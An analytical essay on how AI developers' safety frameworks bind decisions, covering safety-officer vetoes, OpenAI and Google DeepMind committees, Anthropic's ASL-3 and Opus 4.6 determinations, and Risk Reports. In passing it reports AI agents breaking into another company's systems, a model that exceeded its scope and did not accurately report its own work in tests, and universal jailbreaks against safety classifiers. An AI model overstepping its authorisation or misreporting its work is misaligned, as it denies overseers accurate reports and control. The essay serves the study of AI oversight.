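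Prosecutors using the Justice Department's guide may ask whether any deals were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized as a result of compliance concerns". Here the best evidence in the record would be a dated plan for a launch on 1 June, the officer's written refusal on 26 May because the results were missing, and a launch on 22 June. A launch on 1 June to a few vetted customers would also count, because the company would have protected the model differently than planned. Even dated documents can mislead, because the refusal may not have caused any delay if the company lacked enough computers to serve the model before the middle of June.

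A procedure can bind without passing every test. An officer with a secure veto can make an unpublished rule bind, and wide publicity can partly make up for the lack of a veto. One breach does not prove that a rule has no force. The Justice Department's guide lets prosecutors give credit to a good programme that failed to prevent an infraction. But a rule with no veto, no trigger, no exposure and no protection against amendment depends on the goodwill of the person it is supposed to restrain.

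### When the evidence looks the same either way

Suppose a rule requires a company to wait three weeks for test results before a launch, but the chief executive would have waited that long anyway. The company complies fully, yet the rule makes no difference to the launch. Political scientists have debated the same problem with treaties for decades. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states generally comply with their agreements despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

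Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need more enforcement. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

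AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so a record of full compliance may mean that a company wrote down what it was already doing. Compliance is more informative when a framework demands more, but the developer is then also more tempted to breach or amend it.

A cautious company's rule may still constrain it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) revisited Beth Simmons's work on an International Monetary Fund treaty and asked whether states comply with a treaty because it compels them to or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A safety framework might likewise attract cautious leaders and then hold them, or their successors, to its rules when a competitor pulls ahead. That situation is foreseeable,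 so a rule may bind even if it has changed nothing so far.

Conversely, a rule can work by deterrence and leave no record of refusals. If the head of product knows that the safety officer will refuse to sign without the evaluation results, he will book the laboratory early enough to have them. The files will then contain no refusals, just as they would if the officer signed everything. An investigator could instead check whether teams began scheduling evaluations earlier once the rule took effect. The company could also test its sign-off by submitting a report with a result missing, much as the Justice Department's guide suggests testing an internal hotline by tracking a report from start to finish.

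Outsiders can apply the veto, trigger and amendment tests to the published text, at least as a first approximation. For the record test they depend on leaks, investigations and whatever the company discloses, because they see only the decisions that the company took. A model released three weeks late looks the same to them as one that was always due on that date, and they may never hear of a model that the company abandoned. A company has a reason to publicise cases where its procedures worked, so a disclosure that embarrasses it, such as Anthropic's account of its own breaches in 2024, deserves more weight.

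### Can a procedure bind without a fixed limit?

A fixed substantive limit has content that does not depend on the company's judgement at the time, such as a ban on releasing any model that passes a named test until a named safeguard is in place. As Anthropic made its standards more general, critics asked whether the remaining procedures could restrain it. A commenter on version 2.0 in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* accepted that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance, but said this made the procedural checks very important. The commenter thought these checks were little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

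The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, went further and saw almost no meaningful commitments about model releases in the new version. His objection to its standard of a "strong argument" for safety was that Anthropic itself would "decide what is a good argument". The general case against procedures without fixed limits has four premises:

1. A purely procedural rule excludes no outcome, because the company can complete every step and still release the model. This is true by definition.
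2. The people who carry out the steps want the release or answer to somebody who does. This is empirical, and varies between companies.
3. When enough is at stake, they can always write a justification that satisfies them. This is empirical.
4. If a step still gets in the way, the company can change it. Whether it may do so depends on the text, and whether it would is empirical.

If all four premises hold, the procedure never changes a decision. The second fails wherever an independent board or outside reviewer has a real veto. The third is probably too strong, since some scientists would refuse to sign a report that calls a model safe while stating that its evaluation is unfinished. The fourth applies equally to fixed limits, which a company can amend just as easily in the same document. The commenter's complaint about amendments concerned the pause promise, which was a substantive commitment.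 Even while that promise stood, GovAI thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The main advantage of a fixed limit is that everybody can see when the company has crossed it.

The reply is that procedures bind by forcing people to give reasons, creating records and giving dissenters standing. It has three premises:

1. People who have to write down their reasons abandon some plans that they cannot defend on paper. This is empirical.
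2. Records let colleagues, directors and investigators compare those reasons with what happened, and people who expect this take more care. This is empirical.
3. An employee can object that the report is missing without having to prove that the model is dangerous. The rule itself gives her this ground, but whether she uses it and whether managers listen are empirical questions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, makes a related argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the original idea did not need ironclad commitments, only something like "it would be embarrassing to fall short" of a standard. Anthropic believes the RSP succeeded as an internal forcing function, though that is the company's judgement of itself. Karnofsky's argument gives the reply only partial support, because embarrassment requires a clear standard, and few people would be embarrassed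 if critics judged their strong argument merely adequate.

The best evidence for the reply comes from American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but not to put the environment first. Agencies must take what Greczmiel, in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, calls a "hard look". *Price of Speed*, a defence of the act, describes it as "purely procedural". Yet NEPA is one of the most litigated federal statutes, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (Thomas, Howe and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the Supreme Court's complaint that the act has become a "blunt and haphazard tool" for opponents of projects. That complaint suggests that the act's procedures do have an effect.

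Procedures without fixed limits can bind, but under NEPA opponents can sue an agency that skips a step, and the agency cannot rewrite the statute. A voluntary safety framework lacks both safeguards. The invented developer faces no opponents who can sue it, and its safety officer must decide on 22 May whether to insist on a rule that her employer wrote.

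## Designated decision-makers

The safety officer in the invented case at least knows that refusing is her job. Without such a post, a dozen people might hear that the evaluation will be late, and each might assume that somebody else will object. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played them the sounds of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it while the seizure was still going on, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

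A study of workplaces is better evidence, because colleagues in a company know one another. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) compared ways of bringing more women and black people into management. The researchers surveyed 708 private American workplaces about their personnel practices and matched the answers to the staff figures that employers reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002, so they could follow each workplace before and after it adopted a programme. Training managers about bias and grading them on diversity had the least effect. Making somebody responsible, through a plan, a committee or full-time staff, brought the broadest gains. Setting up a diversity committee raised the odds of a manager being a white woman by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. The starting numbers were small, and a 27% rise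 in the odds takes a group from 2% of managers to only about 2.5%. Training and mentoring also worked better where somebody was responsible for the results.

Workplaces that appoint a committee may also be trying harder in other ways, and a comparison like this cannot fully separate those effects from the committee's. Anybody could also measure progress on diversity each year from a government form, but there is no such measure for a safety officer's work. A safety officer may also have to hold up a product that the rest of the company wants to sell, which a diversity committee rarely has to do.

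Naming a decision-maker can also concentrate the judgement in someone with a stake in the launch. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, supported them at first. The presidential commission on the disaster heard that a more senior manager then asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and the launch went ahead. Everybody in the room knew Lund was responsible for the engineering judgement, but he also had a duty to the business, whose most important customer was impatient to launch.

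### The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a non-exhaustive list of six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The officer oversees the policy, interprets it, proposes updates to it, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, and receives reports of noncompliance.

Approval is the most important of these. The RSO and the chief executive jointly decide whether to approve each Risk Report. This should require both to agree, which gives the RSO a veto on paper. However, the policy has no rules for resolving a disagreement between them, or on who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses to sign, the veto constrains the chief executive only to the extent that replacing the RSO would be embarrassing.

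Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. For a model launched between reports, the safeguard is the general duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve "relevant" decisions, and the RSO also decides what "relevant" means.

Contract review may be where an officer can intervene with the least disruption. Suppose a large customer wants guaranteed uninterrupted access to a model for two years, or wants to run it without the filters that block questions about weapons. Once Anthropic has signed, any later restriction on the model means breaching the contract as well as losing revenue. An officer who sees the draft can ask for an exception. However, the officer's duty is only to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, and it does not expressly include the power to stop one.

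The RSO can also require Anthropic to obtain an outside review without anyone else's agreement. This applies when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the RSO judges that the report's redactions would prevent a reader from assessing its conclusions. The chief executive, the Board and the Trust can each trigger the same requirement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could skip the full assessment of a model that was not notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, but the RSO could order the assessment anyway. Version 3.4 has neither this power nor the preliminary stage it belonged to.

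The RSO interprets the policy, gives approvals under it and polices compliance, and combining these jobs causes most trouble where the policy is vague. For example, Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks from sabotage or automated research "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed. Suppose an engineer believes that a model her colleagues use internally is much riskier than anything Anthropic has analysed in public, but the RSO decides that the increase is not significant, so the 30 days never start. The engineer can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and if the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, a member of the Board must receive it as well. But whoever investigates has to know what "significantly" means, and the RSO decides that. The extra recipients would therefore help against an officer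 who buried complaints, but much less against an honest officer who read the word generously.

Accountants avoid this problem by separating duties, so that the person who authorises a payment does not also reconcile the account. Combining duties may make sense here, because few people understand both the tests and the policy, and staff who must decide quickly whether a rule applies need one person who can tell them. Anthropic could keep that advantage and still reduce the risk by recording the RSO's interpretations where all staff can read them. Employees would then notice if the interpretation of a word changed to a more convenient one.

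### Two co-founders in the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). According to the news site AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, while McCandlish remained chief technology officer. Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy. There has been no clear sign that anyone has replaced Kaplan, though the policy doesn't name the RSO.

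Both men have had senior roles in building the models whose release they had to approve, and both have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, describes a company through which the seven co-founders will together cast 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The special share that carries these votes has no economic rights, but founders normally hold ordinary shares too, and a successful launch makes those more valuable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the financial motive but does not remove it, since someone who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be large.

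Anthropic applies a stricter standard to external reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Applying the same rule to senior employees would be impractical in an industry that pays people in shares, but the rule suggests that Anthropic takes financial conflicts of interest seriously.

The opposite danger is an officer who is independent but easy to ignore. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned the bank about its sales culture. HBOS disputed his account, and an investigation it commissioned from KPMG had sided with the bank. But HBOS had needed a rescue in 2008, partly because of reckless lending. A chief executive would find it much harder to quietly dismiss a co-founder like Kaplan. His colleagues know that he understands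 the science, and his resignation over a launch would be front-page news.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether an officer's standing matters. They scored the strength of risk management at more than seventy of the largest American bank holding companies, based on whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

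Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers. Controlling for lasting differences between banks does not rule this out, because a bank can become more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. The finding is still encouraging for Anthropic's arrangement, since a co-founder would score very well on rank and pay. But the index was designed for officers whose job was risk. A bank's chief risk officer does not usually run the lending business, whereas Anthropic's RSO has also been its chief technology officer or chief science officer. The study is therefore good evidence for seniority but has little bearing on whether one person should do both jobs.

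Kaplan has also defended weakening the policy. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, he told *Time* that the company had not felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. He may well be right, and the person who applies a policy every day is well placed to see which parts do not work. But the chief executive and the RSO are the people who propose changes to the RSP, so staff who want somebody to defend the existing text cannot assume that the RSO will do it.

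In February, thezvi described the required approvals from the chief science officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust as veto points on big advances in capability, and considered them among the few parts of version 3.0 that mattered. However, the Board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when a comparison with other developers plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Otherwise, only the chief science officer and the chief executive, co-founders who have worked together for years, hold a veto.

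### Committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI gives the equivalent work to a committee. Under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence on whether a model has reached the High or Critical level in a dangerous ability. It also reviews whether the proposed safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation and decides whether to release the model. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

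OpenAI's group only advises leadership, so it fails the veto test unless leadership habitually follows its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time. Still, if OpenAI released a dangerous model against the group's advice, leadership would clearly be responsible, and there would be a record of the advice. At Anthropic, the RSO has more formal power, but two people share the decision, and each could later claim to have relied on the other.

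The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework names three internal committees that may give approval, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Google can put a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" has judged its safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The September 2025 version extended the reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The release rule is stronger than OpenAI's because Google can't release the model without a positive judgement. But Google chooses which body is appropriate, and the members are its own executives. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, is a co-founder of DeepMind, so the company has much the same conflict of interest as Anthropic.

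OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. In its post on the path to Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until it had set stricter security requirements for their environment, and it restarted the largest on 28 August. Its safety overview of the model, GPT-6 Astra, also describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

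A blocking evaluation keeps a model out of use until somebody clears it, whereas an advisory one lets the model go ahead unless somebody in charge stops it. Anyone who wants to go ahead despite a blocking evaluation has to ask for an exception, which is awkward and leaves a record. OpenAI presented these measures as working practices, not as amendments to its framework, so they may be easier to relax. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained the August pause by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This wording leaves OpenAI's leaders to judge when to act.

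### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Major developers had rarely shelved a finished model on safety grounds, so the case is a good test of who can block a release and on what evidence.

OpenAI's explanation came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it reported its work to users, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations,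 which press accounts did not identify. But Jain also said the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which reports that researchers had flagged the problems during internal testing.

It remains unclear who made the decision. The reports attribute it to OpenAI as a company, and Jain explained it without claiming to have made it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it. Altman may have decided after reading the test results, in which case the only safeguard was his own caution. Or perhaps the safety team declined to approve the model and nobody more senior overruled them, which would mean that someone below the chief executive had an effective veto.

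The reasons OpenAI gave do not match a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Its thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, not a tendency to exceed instructions or misreport finished work. That tendency could still have entered a framework review indirectly, because a model with dangerous abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against misuse by its users. But Jain said OpenAI sets an "extremely high" bar for "safety and alignment" in models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. That sounds more like a general standard for releases than a step in the framework.

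OpenAI's treatment of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, supports the same conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its highest level, and OpenAI went ahead with limits on access. OpenAI then stopped Astra's successor for failings that the framework does not list. Safeguards can justify releasing a very capable model, and both decisions may have been right, but they suggest that something other than the framework stopped the release in September.

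The slowdown in August is a better example of the framework at work. OpenAI found that the first Astra might be at the Critical level, where the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, and it slowed the model down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. The finding led to the kind of consequence the framework had set out in advance. The obvious rival explanation is the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier, which OpenAI itself gave as the reason for the two-week training pause.

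The shelving still shows that test results can change a release at OpenAI, whoever made the decision. OpenAI gave up a launch that it had planned for the following month, on the eve of an event where it usually announces products. It also had other motives, because after a summer of incidents, another one involving a model already known to exceed its instructions would have been very damaging. OpenAI had less to lose than it might have, since it had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and said more were coming soon. A case in which test results alone stopped a launch, with no scandal in the news and no other new models to sell, would be stronger evidence.

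Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The RSP leaves room for such a pause, since it commits Anthropic to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the policy does not cover. Kaplan may have pressed for the pause or signed off on it, but because the chief executive wanted it, the pause does not show whether the RSO could stop a launch that the chief executive wanted.

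## Written capability and safeguards determinations

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) base their decisions on documents that other people write. Under version 2 of the policy, these were a Capability Report on how dangerous a model was and a Safeguards Report on how well Anthropic had protected it. The two executives then recorded a determination that the model had or had not crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both documents with Risk Reports, which cover many models at once.

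### From testing to approval under version 2

In version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and required a full assessment if it was. A model met this standard if its effective compute on risk-related tests had grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) had accumulated.

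The full assessment had four parts. Staff mapped the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and argued that they had not missed an important one. They ran tests that would give strong evidence if the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that they had tried hard enough to draw those skills out. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them, so they tested versions without safety training and considered what a realistic attacker could add, such as expert prompts and software tools. Finally, they informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic wanted the testing and the decision finished within about a month.

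Staff then set out the findings in the Capability Report, argued that the model was far enough below each threshold, and recommended whether to deploy it. Internal teams and outside experts commented on the report, and the chief executive and the RSO decided whether to deploy. The comments could arrive after the decision and then served only to improve later assessments, though the two executives would "likely" ask for them first on high-stakes issues. Before deploying the model, the executives had to share their decision, the report and the comments with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

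If staff could not make the case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. For the first weapons threshold, this meant applying the ASL-3 deployment and security standards and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. Staff described the safeguards in a Safeguards Report and had to show, for example, that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model and that Anthropic would find and fix a breach quickly. Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on meeting the security standard. The same two executives judged this report and had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

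When the safeguards were not ready, the executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those were impossible, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, to delete its weights. It thought either step would rarely be necessary. It also promised to pause training any model that was at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

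### An argument in place of a test

Anthropic says that safety cases inspired this process. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Until then, operators mainly had to follow detailed rules. Afterwards, each operator had to argue, with evidence, that its own platform was safe, and a regulator had to accept the argument. This requires operators to consider hazards that the writers of the general rules did not foresee. Anthropic adopted this kind of argument but had no regulator to accept it, so its executives approved the case that its staff wrote.

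The change also shifted the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that passed two of the five sample tasks for autonomy would not have triggered the warning, however worrying staff found the rest of its work. Under version 2, not knowing whether a model had reached a capability threshold had the same consequence as finding that it had. That rule would have solved the invented developer's problem with its late test results, because without them it would have had no case to present on 1 June.

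Executives still have to decide whether the case is good enough, so a rule that requires stronger safeguards when there is doubt depends on their willingness to admit doubt. They admitted it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not, or did not fully, for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months later.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes how the company reached its decision. The Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the Capability Report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote an independent critique. The RSO and the chief executive received both documents. The testers examined several snapshots of each model from different points in training. Because some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking, the testers reported the best scores that any snapshot achieved.

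Most of the tests were designed to rule out a danger. A poor score would show that the model lacked a skill it needed to help someone make a weapon, but a good score would not show that it could help. The table gives the main results on biological weapons.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a weapon, compared with people who had only the internet | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
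| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules the danger out; above 0.8 points to ASL-3 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as an earlier model already was |

In the first test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The second score was 2.53 times the first, which was below the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. Every participant's plan contained a critical failure.

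The model would have passed a fixed test with a limit of 2.8. However, both averages had a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of those margins, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could not show whether the model was acceptable or dangerous. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit. It was also concerned that the model had exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task, and that Deloitte's specialists had reported substantially higher risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon.

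On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but had not confirmed this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the new safeguards. Separate AI models, called classifiers, monitored users' requests to Opus 4 and its answers, and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. At first this covered only biological weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. The classifiers required extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

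According to Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the security measures included more than 100 controls. Two people had to authorise any access to the model weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that stored them, because the weights are such a large file that a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection.

The decision does well on the trigger test. Anthropic had said in advance what it would do if it could not rule out the danger, and then did it. It also treated two models differently on the same day, broadly in line with their scores. This difference is some of the best evidence that a safety framework has affected a release.

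The assessment was only part of the reason Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model to that standard even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted to have the protections ready in advance and to learn from operating them. The threshold still mattered, because without it there would have been no ASL-3 standard to prepare for. But the case is not evidence of whether the veto works, because nobody had to refuse anything and Anthropic has not disclosed any launch date that it moved. Eight days before applying the standard, Anthropic had also made its security requirements slightly easier to meet by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats the protections had to withstand.

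Anthropic described the safeguards as "precautionary" and said it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This makes them sound more voluntary than they were, because its policy required them once it could not make that case. Anthropic has kept them and now promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. Anyone can try to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic pays people who find universal jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot easily check whether two people really authorise access to the weights.

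### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen people

The next difficult decision concerned an AI research threshold in version 2.2 called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross once it could do everything a junior remote researcher at Anthropic does. Such a model would need ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. Anthropic would also need to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

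On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

According to the system card for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, so they no longer helped to rule out the higher level. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the card, notes that in one experimental set-up the model made a task run 427 times faster, against a threshold of 100 times. Anthropic associated even a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. Staff also estimated how much the model had raised their own productivity, but their answers ranged so widely, from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, that they cannot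 settle much.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey as Anthropic had used it in its first Risk Report, published later that February. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 did not at first choose "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic contacted these five and wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

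METR had other objections to the survey:

- "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.
- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that it had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.
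- The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the higher level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- METR's own experiments have found that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

METR also thought the survey's question was too narrow. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up dramatically without full automation.

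METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

Version 2 required Anthropic to show that Opus 4.6 was sufficiently far below the threshold, not merely to believe that it probably was. If METR is right about the evidence, Anthropic could not show this and should have acted as though the model had crossed. It partly did so, by writing the sabotage risk report that the threshold required even though it found that the model had not reached the threshold. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report, meeting the AI R&D-4 standard, for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, to avoid relying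 on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments". The report for Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

This was a sensible response to bad measurements, and writing the report was much less of a burden than delaying the model would have been. But formally declaring the threshold crossed would also have required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which called for at least ASL-4 security against state-backed thieves. According to GovAI, Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. No evidence suggests that this influenced the finding, but Anthropic itself later gave this kind of incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and the promise of a written case that came with it.

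thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that "the system for that has broken down". The two determinations support this view. In both, the tests were inconclusive, but in 2025 Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason to act as though the model had crossed, whereas in 2026 it asked its staff and concluded that the model had not.

### Risk Reports

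Version 3 no longer ties the main document to a particular model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and another in August. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than an earlier report analysed. At a minimum, this second group includes any model that carries out large-scale research without human involvement.

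For each threat, Anthropic has to present the evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, give an overall assessment, and then make a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The report must also cover any important departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, any goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic missed, and any decisions to use a covered model internally between reports, including whether those decisions still look reasonable.

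Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models would pose the risk anyway. If it does so and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Internal experts draft the report. Other staff comment on it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether to approve it. The Board and the Trust receive it only after that decision, unless it relies so heavily on comparison with competitors that they must also approve it.

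Under Version 2, Anthropic had to determine whether a model was below the threshold or well enough protected, and the model's usefulness was irrelevant. Under the new risk-benefit determination, Anthropic can conclude that a model poses a serious risk and release it anyway, as long as it explains why the benefits are greater. The company would be weighing the benefits of a product it sells and sincerely believes in.

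The new arrangement has advantages. It covers internal models, which GovAI welcomes because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it. GovAI also says that no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Reporting on all models together suits risks such as sabotage, which depend on how well the company monitors its AI systems in general. When a report blocks nothing, the people writing it also have less reason to play down what they find. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, counts this in its favour. The Opus 4.6 survey suggests that he has a point, since people can be more candid about a model when an awkward answer will not delay it.

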